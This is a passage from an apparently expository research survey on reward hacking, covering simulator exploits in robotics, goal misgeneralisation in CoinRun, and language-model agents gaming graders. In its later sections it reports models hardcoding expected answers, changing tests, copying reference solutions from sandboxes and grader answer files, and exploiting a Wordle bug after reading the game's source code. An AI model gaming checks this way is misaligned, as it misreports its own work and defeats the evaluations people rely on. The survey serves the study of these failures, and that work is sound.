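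The recordings explain much of the failure. They contain 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the copies had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of episodes in the copies ended in a fall. The policies also moved into positions and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' policy. The missing falls are much like what happened in *Doom* at a low temperature, where the learned model no longer produced the danger that the policy was supposed to avoid.

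Singh found that penalising uncertain predictions, the obvious defence against policies that exploit errors in the dynamics, could backfire. In a rebuilt copy with such a penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every test episode. In a simulator trained on six million moments of simulated movement, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to exploit the reward by ending the episode immediately, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

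More accurate prediction did not solve the problem either. Singh trained the original network further on data from the MuJoCo model, producing 18 new versions. All 18 predicted movement better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Engineers usually measure accuracy along recorded movements, but a policy in training soon moves in ways that differ from those recordings.

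The evidence from robot arms is weaker. Several groups now train robots inside networks that generate video of what would happen next. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated video of a successful grasp next to the real outcome of the same actions, in which the grasp fails. A policy trained on such videos is rewarded for actions that fail in reality.

Jiang and colleagues also compared methods on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration of each task. An earlier method that trained entirely on generated video raised success on one group of tasks from 36.4% to 65.4%, but success on long tasks stayed at 13.8%. Their own method reached 35.8% on the long tasks. It started some of the generated episodes near the points where the policy tended to fail, so that fewer errors could build up, and updated the video network with examples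 of the policy's new behaviour. The earlier method may have failed to improve on long tasks because the policy was exploiting errors in the generated video, or because long generated videos were too poor to learn from. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward when a video looks unreliable. A separate network gives each short clip a score H between 0 and 1, where higher means less reliable, and the policy receives

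R_adjusted = (1 − αH)R,

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. They tested the result on a real robot, a G1, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. Average success rose from 67.5% to 80.0%, which is a rise from 27 successes to 32 out of 40. A difference of five could easily be luck, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Planning with a learned model does not always lead to exploitation of the model's errors. The method in *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead and replans after every move. On a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that this is because errors have little time to build up over a short plan and replanning corrects them.

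### Why better models remain exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal account of why these problems are hard to eliminate. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true dynamics T, and let T′ be the dynamics of a simulator. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order. The quadruped maps contain many such pairs. For example, π could be a gait that covers 900 mm in both maps, and π′ a gait from the misleading corner.

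The definition follows Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with two sets of dynamics in place of two reward functions. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of available policies is large and continuous. The only exceptions are pairs of dynamics that produce the same ranking of policies and dynamics under which all policies score the same. Improving a simulator therefore makes its errors smaller but does not usually remove every wrong ranking.

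Reward hacking is somewhat easier to rule out than exploits of imperfect dynamics. If an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, then, under mild conditions, some imperfect reward function exists that never reverses the true ranking of any two of them. The paper shows that these conditions do not guarantee the same for imperfect dynamics. The two cases differ because a policy's return is a simple weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the dynamics in a much more complicated way, since each move affects every state that follows.

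The theorem concerns whether a wrong ranking exists, and two mediocre policies in the wrong order are enough to make a simulator exploitable. It does not predict whether training will find a wrong ranking or whether the error will be large enough to matter. With a small tolerance allowed, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur. That fits the pendulum result, where the plans were short.

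### What happens if the flaw is still there

In the tests where researchers traced a failure to a particular error, the system they moved the policy to lacked that error. Monsters in the real *Doom* keep firing, and the MuJoCo robot falls over when it loses its balance, so the exploits failed. The environment-bound view and the shared-flaw view both predict this. Moving a policy from simulation to reality tests transfer very directly, but it cannot show what the policy would do in a new environment that still has the flaw.

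A more revealing test would keep the flaw and change something else. Singh's three copies could be used for this, because they all learned from the same recordings, which contain no falls. A policy trained in one copy would probably also get a high return in the others, even though it falls in MuJoCo, but this is a prediction.

Wellmer and Kwok came close to such a test with the car-racing game. They trained two models on the same recordings and had the controller practise in both. It scored 398 in the real game, compared with 399 after practice in a single model. If the two models had contained unrelated errors, practising in both should have reduced the reward from exploiting each error, so the lack of improvement could mean the models shared errors. Wellmer and Kwok instead suggest that the controller struggled to interpret the internal memories of two different networks. The experiment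 does not show which explanation is right.

Ordinary physics simulators can also have shared flaws. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits RoboTwin, a current benchmark for robot arms, and finds contact errors much like the one that launched the soft robots. The errors are concentrated in five tasks where the robot puts an object into a thin-walled container. For one policy, 40 of 44 failures on these tasks involved a contact error, compared with 12 of 146 on the other 45 tasks. Even a scripted program that knew the exact position of every object failed this way. The script failed 22 times at placing a can in a basket, and in 16 of those failures the simulator threw the can out. When the researchers limited how the simulator separates overlapping objects and replayed the 22 attempts, 13 succeeded.

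These errors usually kept the robot from succeeding, but they also occurred in 19 of the policy's successful episodes, 16 of them in the basket task, where a can that flies out sometimes lands back inside. There is no sign that the policy had learned to cause these errors. But if further training taught a policy to exploit the error in one of the five tasks, practice on the other four could reinforce the exploit instead of removing it, because they contain the same kind of error.

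## What training on many environments does to an exploit

Whether a policy trained on all 50 RoboTwin tasks would learn to exploit the contact error depends on how much reward the exploit gains in the five tasks the error mostly affects, how much the same behaviour loses in the other 45, and whether the policy can distinguish between the tasks.

### Why the best training score is too high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give simulation optimisation bias a precise definition. Let ξ be one environment drawn at random from some distribution, such as simulators with different amounts of friction. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return in that environment of a policy with weights θ. Training on n sampled environments searches for the policy with the highest average,

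Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)]/n.

The bias is

bₙ = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)].

The first term is the score that the best policy for a sample gets on that sample, averaged over all the samples one might draw. The second is the best average score that a single policy could get over the whole distribution.

The bias is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and taking a maximum is convex. To see this directly, let θ* be the best policy over the whole distribution. On any sample, the best policy for that sample scores at least as high as θ*. Averaged over all possible samples, θ*'s score equals its true score, so the average score of the best policies for each sample is at least that high.

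The bias also never increases as n grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 environments in turn gives n + 1 smaller sets of n. A policy's average score over all the environments equals the mean of its averages over the smaller sets. A single policy cannot beat the best policy chosen separately for each smaller set, so the expected best score on n + 1 environments is no higher than on n. The true optimum does not depend on n, so the bias cannot increase either.

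For example, suppose honest play scores 1 in every environment, while a glitch scores 10 in 1% of environments and 0 in the rest. If a policy must behave the same way everywhere, honest play is best, with a true average of 1. With one training environment, the expected best score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, a bias of 0.09. The bias falls to about 0.05 with five environments and about 0.004 with ten, because the glitch then beats honest play only if at least two of the ten are flawed.

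### Which exploits survive variety

Now keep the same scores but fix the training set at n environments, exactly one of which has the flaw. A policy that always tries the glitch averages 10/n. A policy that recognises the flawed environment, and uses the glitch only there, averages

(10 + (n − 1) × 1)/n = 1 + 9/n.

If the flaw is in every environment, always using the glitch averages 10.

| Policy | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 1,000 |
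|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always tries a glitch that works in one environment | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Uses that glitch only where it works | 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.009 |
| Uses a glitch that works everywhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Training on varied environments therefore filters out a local glitch only if the policy cannot tell which environment it is in, and it never filters out a flaw that all the environments share. For a local glitch, always trying it scores worse than honest play once n exceeds 10, but using it only where it works scores better at any n.

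The advantage of using the exploit selectively shrinks to less than 1% of the average score at n = 1,000, so training may not find that strategy. If the policy recognises the flawed environment by an incidental feature, such as its background, it will probably play without the exploit in new environments, and a test on them would miss an exploit that the policy still uses in training.

Simulation optimisation bias also cannot reveal a flaw shared by every simulator. The "true" optimum is only the best score over the distribution of simulators, so an error present in all of them affects the optimum too. When the glitch works everywhere, the best score on any sample and the true optimum are both 10, so the bias is zero. Muratore and colleagues use an estimate related to the bias to decide when to stop training, but their approximate guarantee covers only new environments from the same distribution.

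### Randomised simulators in robotics

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists what engineers typically vary in domain randomisation: the mass and shape of objects, friction and contact parameters, motor delays, sensor noise, and the colours, lighting and camera position in simulated images. Engineers usually choose new values at the start of an episode. Changing them at every step can cause problems. For example, if the cubes in a stack changed size while their positions stayed fixed, they would overlap or lose contact.

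*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) compares policies that were trained in simulation to rotate an object with a robot hand and then run on the real hand. The median run reached 13 goals in a row when training included all the randomisations and 0 when it included none. Leaving out only the randomised physics gave a median of 2, as did leaving out only a group of effects that the basic simulator did not model.

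Muratore and colleagues, who defined the bias, report a similar contrast on two balancing machines, one that keeps a ball in the centre of a plate and one that holds a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. The researchers then ran 40 trials per policy on the real ball machine and 10 on the real pole machine. The policies trained on a single simulator failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole, while those trained with randomisation mostly succeeded.

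These results measure zero-shot transfer directly, but for whole policies rather than identified exploits. A policy may fail on a real machine because it relied on an error in the simulator, or because it learned to cope with one amount of friction and the machine has another. Training on varied simulations helps in both cases, so the results are much stronger evidence for domain randomisation as a method than for any claim about which exploits it removed.

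*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models domain randomisation as picking one simulator at random from a known set for each episode, without telling the policy which. Ideally, a policy with memory uses the first few steps to identify the simulator and then acts optimally for it. If the set is finite and every two simulators differ clearly somewhere, the total reward such a policy loses in reality grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length. This result also requires, among other conditions, that the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time.

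So the policy in the worked example can keep a local glitch because it can recognise its environment, and in theory the same ability makes domain randomisation work well. A policy could exploit a glitch in one simulator and still behave properly on the real robot, provided it did not mistake the robot for that simulator. Redrawing the parameters at every step would make recognition much harder, because there would be no fixed simulator to identify.

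The guarantee also assumes that one simulator in the set has the same dynamics as reality. If every simulator wrongly creates energy when objects touch, the guarantee does not apply. Varying a contact parameter may change the size of this error without removing it. Training in several physics engines might do more, since Muratore and colleagues note that engines often model friction and contact differently, but an error common to all the engines would remain.

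The choice of what to vary still matters in current work. *DexMani* (2026) trains a robot hand in simulation and runs the policy on the real hand without further training. It describes adding noise to joint and touch readings and varying colours, lighting and the camera's position. These variations change what the policy observes, but on their own they would leave an error in the simulated forces unchanged.

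### A flaw shared by 72 buildings

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how agents exploited a flaw shared by their training environments. They trained robot navigation agents in Habitat, a simulator that uses scans of real buildings, to reach a point at a given distance and direction. When an agent hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, whereas the real robot stops on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall. Agents learned to use this behavior to cut corners, sometimes on paths shorter than any legitimate route.

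All the agents trained in the same 72 buildings, so the layout varied widely while the rule about sliding stayed the same. Three trained with sliding on and six with it off. The score is 0 for a failed run and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Averaging the reported scores within each group gives:

| Test | Three agents trained with sliding | Six agents trained without it |
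|---|---|---|
| Buildings not used in training, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Simulated copy of a laboratory, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| The same copy, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real robot in the laboratory | 0.61 | 0.55 |

In the new buildings, the agents trained with sliding lost 44% of their score when the researchers turned it off. Those trained without it also lost a little over a quarter, because sliding makes the task easier for them too. Only the first group's extra loss suggests that it relied on sliding, and the comparison is imperfect because that group also trained without simulated errors in the robot's movements.

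In Kadian and colleagues' tests, the agents trained with sliding did slightly better on average on the real robot than the others, though they lost more of the score they had earned in the simulated laboratory. These results are milder than the paper's claim that policies that slide "fail disastrously" in the real world. Sliding did make simulated results misleading. Across the nine agents, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18 with sliding on, and 0.84 with it off.

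According to Kadian and colleagues, sliding was the default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab as well as Habitat, and was common in many other simulators, because it makes movement smoother for human players. This counts against the environment-bound view's premise that each program's errors are unique to it.

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained agents in 72 buildings to find the place shown in a photograph. In 14 new buildings, one agent succeeded in 83.6% of runs when the simulator had the flaw that let it slide along obstacles, and in 54.6% when the flaw was removed without retraining the agent. In many of the failures without sliding, the agent got stuck far from the goal, probably because it had learned to slide past obstacles.

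Much of the agent's ordinary skill evidently survived. An agent of the same design trained without sliding from the start succeeded in only 31.7% of runs, well below the agent that had learned with the flaw. Monaci and colleagues suggest that without sliding, an untrained agent gets stuck so often that it rarely sees its goal and learns less about recognising it. Training with sliding did not help an agent whose visual network had already learned to compare images. That agent succeeded in 81.7% of runs after training without sliding, but only 59.5% if it trained with sliding and sliding was removed after training.

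Like box surfing, sliding is a borderline exploit because the agent still reaches the goal. Neither study counted slides, but the results fit the worked example well because varying the buildings did not stop agents from relying on a rule that every building shared.

### CoinRun from 100 levels to 16,000

Video games with generated levels make it possible to measure how much variety a policy needs before it stops depending on particular levels. In CoinRun, the game that Cobbe and colleagues built for this purpose, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of different sizes and tested them zero-shot on new levels. For the larger of two networks, the percentages of levels solved were:

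| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the smaller network, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 shrank the gap from 33 percentage points to 2, but the agent also solved fewer of its training levels, 89% instead of 99%.

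This gap equals the simulation optimisation bias plus the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best policy for all levels, assuming that training finds the best policy for its own sample. In CoinRun the bias must be less than two points, because no policy can solve more than 100% of its training levels and one policy solved 98.3% of new ones. Honest play already earned nearly the maximum, so a trick had little room to beat it in training. Almost the whole gap at 100 levels therefore comes from poor play on new levels.

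CoinRun is better evidence about whether a network can tie its behaviour to particular environments. When the set of levels was fixed, an agent saw each level thousands to millions of times, and at 100 levels it evidently learned responses that suited those levels and few others. An exploit that works in only a few levels could survive in the same way. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) comes closer to testing this, because it used random rewards that no general rule could predict. In a simulated throwing task, agents learned the random rewards perfectly on the training set and did badly on the test set. In another task, the network could not memorise the random rewards even with 100 training seeds, and it learned the true reward instead, as long as any remained. Whether training on varied environments removes such an exploit seems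 to depend on the task and on how much the network can memorise.

The necessary number of levels also varies. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, they gave agents the levels in a fixed order, much as an Atari game does. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

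Actual training does not always follow the theorem about n, which limits an exploit's average score but does not determine what an agent will learn. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The best achievable score cannot rise this way, so training on 1,600 levels must have missed much better policies. Cobbe and colleagues think a larger set helps because it contains a more useful progression from easy levels to hard ones.

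### The moved coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, however much the levels otherwise differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

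An agent that runs right sometimes collects the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. In one level, the agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

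Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall, where the coin had always been. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 runs where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. This suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skill in a new environment but uses it to pursue something other than what the reward specifies. The behaviour comes from a learned goal and not a glitch, because the game's physics and its reward for reaching the coin both work as the makers intended. An agent that exploits a glitch earns a high score without doing the task, whereas the CoinRun agent did the task in training and earned a low score when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between goal misgeneralisation and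 a badly specified reward.

The direction of travel was a shortcut in the sense used for Pong. The Pong agent played worse when its cue became unreliable, but the CoinRun agent kept playing competently while heading to the wrong place. A wrong target can therefore carry over to new levels along with the skill to reach it. This supports the weak-evidence view's prediction that varied training makes bad habits transfer as well as good ones. It does not show that an agent would seek out new glitches, since this agent had never found one.

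More levels of the same kind could not correct the mistake, because moving right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in all of them. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of those levels, as the simple program did in Armstrong's version, its average reward falls by less than 1%. Even this small difference was evidently enough to change what the agent learned.

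The variation did not have to cover every possible position either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication in which placing coins throughout the rightmost 20% of training levels was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that a maze agent needed more variation. They trained it to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they let the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner, the agent did better in fully random mazes, but it kept favouring the corner until the area was quite large.

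## How language-model training differs from training on one game

The game agents' exploits stayed within one game for several reasons. Each policy started from random weights and trained in one environment, and its observations and actions meant nothing in other games. The bug usually existed in only one program. The agent had no prior concept of cheating and found its exploit through long trial and error. Some of these limits barely apply to language models, and others still apply in part.

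### One model and one set of tools for many tasks

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, including program code. Reinforcement learning comes later and often covers many tasks. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on four kinds of task: repairing software, working at a Linux command line, doing office work such as managing email and calendars, and adding features to existing programs. The pool grew to 21,538 tasks, and in the final stage every weight update mixed attempts at all four kinds.

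The joystick movement that moves the chicken across the road in Freeway does something different in Pong. But in *Maco-RL*, software repair and feature-building use the same three tools, which run a shell command, edit a file and submit the work. The command-line tasks also use shell commands, in a different format. An agent that has learned to search a folder in one of these tasks can therefore search one in the others.

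Some ordinary skill does transfer between language-model tasks. With the same number of office tasks, mixed training reached a peak of 80.3% on an office benchmark, compared with 76.5% for training on office tasks alone. The gain is small, but DQN's performance collapsed in a new mode of Freeway. Because ordinary skill transfers between these language-model tasks, an exploit's failure to transfer between them would be more informative than most of the failures in Atari.

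The shared tools also allowed the same kind of cheating in several places. Models sometimes found and used a copy of the reference solution in the sandbox, the isolated computer where an agent works. In one benchmark the copy was in the project's version history, and in the feature-building tasks it was in leftover build folders and package caches. During one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all feature-building attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned reward, so training was reinforcing the copying. These figures don't show whether models carried the habit between environments or learned it separately in each. But because the copies were in different places, no fixed series of commands would have worked everywhere, and the models repeated only the general method of looking for a copy of the answer.

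### Graders that follow one pattern

The usual grader for a coding task is a test suite, which runs the agent's program on set inputs and compares the results with expected answers. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied how agents game such a grader on 154 hard problems from programming contests. For each problem, the agent had a folder containing the question, a solution template, a file of inputs and expected answers, and the script that ran the tests. It could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program (hardcoding), by making the program look them up in the file, or by changing the tests. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, from the agent.

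Nine of the problems had faulty tests. In one problem, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions should count as correct. A vast number of pairs qualify for the simplest input, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1).

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests, 145 clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
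| Method that works only for some inputs, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The last row represents four, three and two problems, and an agent could hardly pass some of them honestly. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hardcoding is debatable in these cases, because the program may answer the question as written.

On the clear problems, no hardcoded program passed all the hidden tests. Such a program works only on the inputs it has stored, so it transfers no better than a memorised series of Atari moves. The method behind it is much more general, because all 154 folders have the same layout. An agent that has learned to open the file of expected answers could do so in every folder.

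In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor, BenchJack, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks for agents. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Of the 219 flaws it listed, most affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. Flaws in the separation between agent and grader were fairly few but tended to affect every task. BenchJack was searching for exploits, so the audit measures what graders allow, which may be far more than ordinary training would find. Still, if developers trained a model on tasks with one of these benchmark-wide flaws, adding more of the tasks would not reduce the share that the model could exploit, because the new tasks would have the same flaw.

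Language-model graders may share biases as well as code. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies *reward hacking* in a setting where a model scores answers against a list of criteria. Models that learned to game the score got worse at the kind of task they had trained on, yet some barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. The paper suggests that the same tricks also earn high scores from that judge. If so, the two graders share a flaw, but the models may instead have kept their general abilities.

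However, there is a good case that a language model's exploits can be as specific to one task as the lagoon exploit in CoastRunners is to that game. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 331 tasks that frontier models had demonstrably hacked, and stress that the exploits are specific to each task and do not come from the software that runs them all. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists a separate exploit for each of a set of research tasks. In one, the grader takes the best of several accuracy measures and compares it with a threshold meant for only one of them. Knowing this does not help with another task on the list, which is to serve requests to a language model faster.

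### Finding an exploit within one attempt

The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of episodes to discover box surfing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a much shorter search. The task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two tool calls to list the folder's contents, notice the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copy the answers out.

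*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measures this sort of discovery in TextArena, a collection of text games. The researchers gave the tested model a simulated file system alongside the game and planted exploits in it. Some games had a file containing the solution, and others had a bug that the model could find by reading the game's source code. In two-player games, where the opponent had no file system, one file revealed the opponent's instructions and another let the model insert text into what the opponent saw. Software recorded every use of a planted exploit, so nobody had to judge the transcripts.

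Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. Difficulty ranged from six guesses down to two in Wordle, from three disks to seven in the Tower of Hanoi, and from 5 shuffling moves to 50 in the 15-puzzle. For most models and games, the share of games with a hack rose as the game got harder. Thaman found the same pattern in office-like computing jobs. When the honest work became longer but the available exploits stayed the same, exploit rates rose for all 13 models tested, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. This may be because looking for a loophole is more worthwhile when the task is harder.

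Language models can find bugs by reading source code as well as by trial and error. The Wordle program, for example, fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. One model, allowed only two guesses, found this bug in the source code before making a guess, called it a "cheat mechanism" and decided to exploit it. An agent learning from pixels would have had to submit short words by accident and be rewarded for them before it could learn the exploit.

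Language models can still learn to hack by trial and error. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier ones, they often needed several games before their first hack. After that they almost always hacked again. The context of the conversation holds this learning, and the weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without it unless training has rewarded the behaviour in the meantime.

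### What it means to know about cheating

These models clearly have a general idea of cheating, which the environment-bound view assumes a policy lacks. In another Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell a bug from a rule. It rejected the short-guess bug because it broke the rules, then looked for where the program stored the secret word.

In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, typically about saving time. One model found a folder of metadata beside the log files and reasoned that checking it first would be more efficient than scanning the logs.

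Knowledge of cheating also doesn't amount to a general tendency to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* compares 12 models across all four kinds of exploit. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution in 56.3% of runs but never tampered with what its opponent saw. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. In the published rates for the 12 models, opening the solution has a correlation of about 0.01 with exploiting a bug and 0.18 with reading the opponent's instructions. Each rate comes from a few dozen runs at most, and the resulting noise pulls correlations towards zero. But a strong general tendency behind all four exploits should still have produced higher correlations than these.

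### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

An experiment by Çağatan and Zhao (2026) separates the effect of pretraining from that of training on many tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* uses nine of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 for reinforcement learning agents. Çağatan and Zhao turned the puzzles into text, so that a language model reads the grid and replies with a move. Since the models might have read about the puzzles in pretraining, the instructions gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, with no mention of a goal or a reward.

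Five of the puzzles have two scores. The observed reward is what the agent receives, and the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao report the gap between the two, which is less direct than counting hacks. They tested four models without any training on the puzzles, for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. Two of them scored as follows:

| Puzzle | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
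|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor: a short cut costs reward only if a supervisor is present | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering: a bucket makes all the plants look watered | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Sokoban: pushing a box can do irreversible damage | 41.18 | 34.78 | 32.32 | 22.82 |
| Boat Race: arrow tiles pay for movement in the right direction | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
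| Safe Interruptibility: a tile may shut the agent down | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

The gap in Absent Supervisor is poor evidence that the models exploited the supervisor's absence. They took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and a model that had never noticed the supervisor would produce the same gap. A high hidden score can also come from an error. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned its high hidden score in Safe Interruptibility by mistaking the shutdown tile for something to collect.

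Boat Race is the environment most similar to CoastRunners. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the track. Part of the problem was that nobody had told the models what to do. When Çağatan and Zhao told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They note that it still scored below Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which was not given that instruction.

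They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on four of the puzzles. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on every puzzle and showed no comparable gap. In Boat Race, they found the back-and-forth loop immediately and stayed with it. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Its runs on both puzzles stopped before they had fully converged. The problem remained when they gave credit for individual steps, prompted the models to explore, lengthened their memory or rewarded more varied output.

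Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". They argue that a model that can already read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries the better policy that training could have reinforced. The failed remedies support this explanation for these puzzles, but the Boat Race figures suggest a simpler contributing cause. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by going round the track, while the trained models earned 22 from the loop. Because this reward rule made the difference so small, training put almost no pressure on a model to switch from the loop to the track.

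The designers also built these puzzles to make the two rewards diverge, so the results cannot show how often the rewards diverge in ordinary training tasks. They do show that pretraining shortens the search for an exploit even when the agent trains on a single environment. In Boat Race, the model rediscovered the looping exploit, but no one tested the trained model on a different track. Çağatan and Zhao say the next step is to study transfer to agents that use tools or write code.

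### When someone changes the grader or the sandbox

Closing a loophole often works. Thaman restricted the agents' access to files, tightened the graders' checks and randomised some intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Without the answer file, o3 solved the log task without cheating. Thaman counted exploits and ordinary successes separately, which the Atari experiments did not do. The results contradict another premise of the environment-bound view, that an agent has no other strategy once its exploit stops working.

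A small change in the setup can be enough to stop a model from using an exploit that still works. In one Wordle experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the instructions gave the location of the solution file, and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run. When the same models had to find the file themselves, they never opened it, although it was in the folder they started in. The models may have taken the directions as permission to read the file, so removing them may have done more than make the file harder to find.

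A habit that earned reward in training can fail completely under a different grader. *RLAR* (2026) describes models trained on maths problems with three different learned graders. All of them adopted one benchmark's answer format and used it everywhere, and the learned graders accepted it even where it was wrong. On GSM8K, which required another format, the models scored 0.00. This score shows that the habit failed, but not whether the models could still do the maths.

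Patches work less well against an attacker who looks for new exploits. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, which nearly eliminated almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others often let the agent and the grader run in the same place, which a local repair does not change. Three rounds of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. Patched Go programs also remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack, but the attacker eventually found no exploits in some of these graders.

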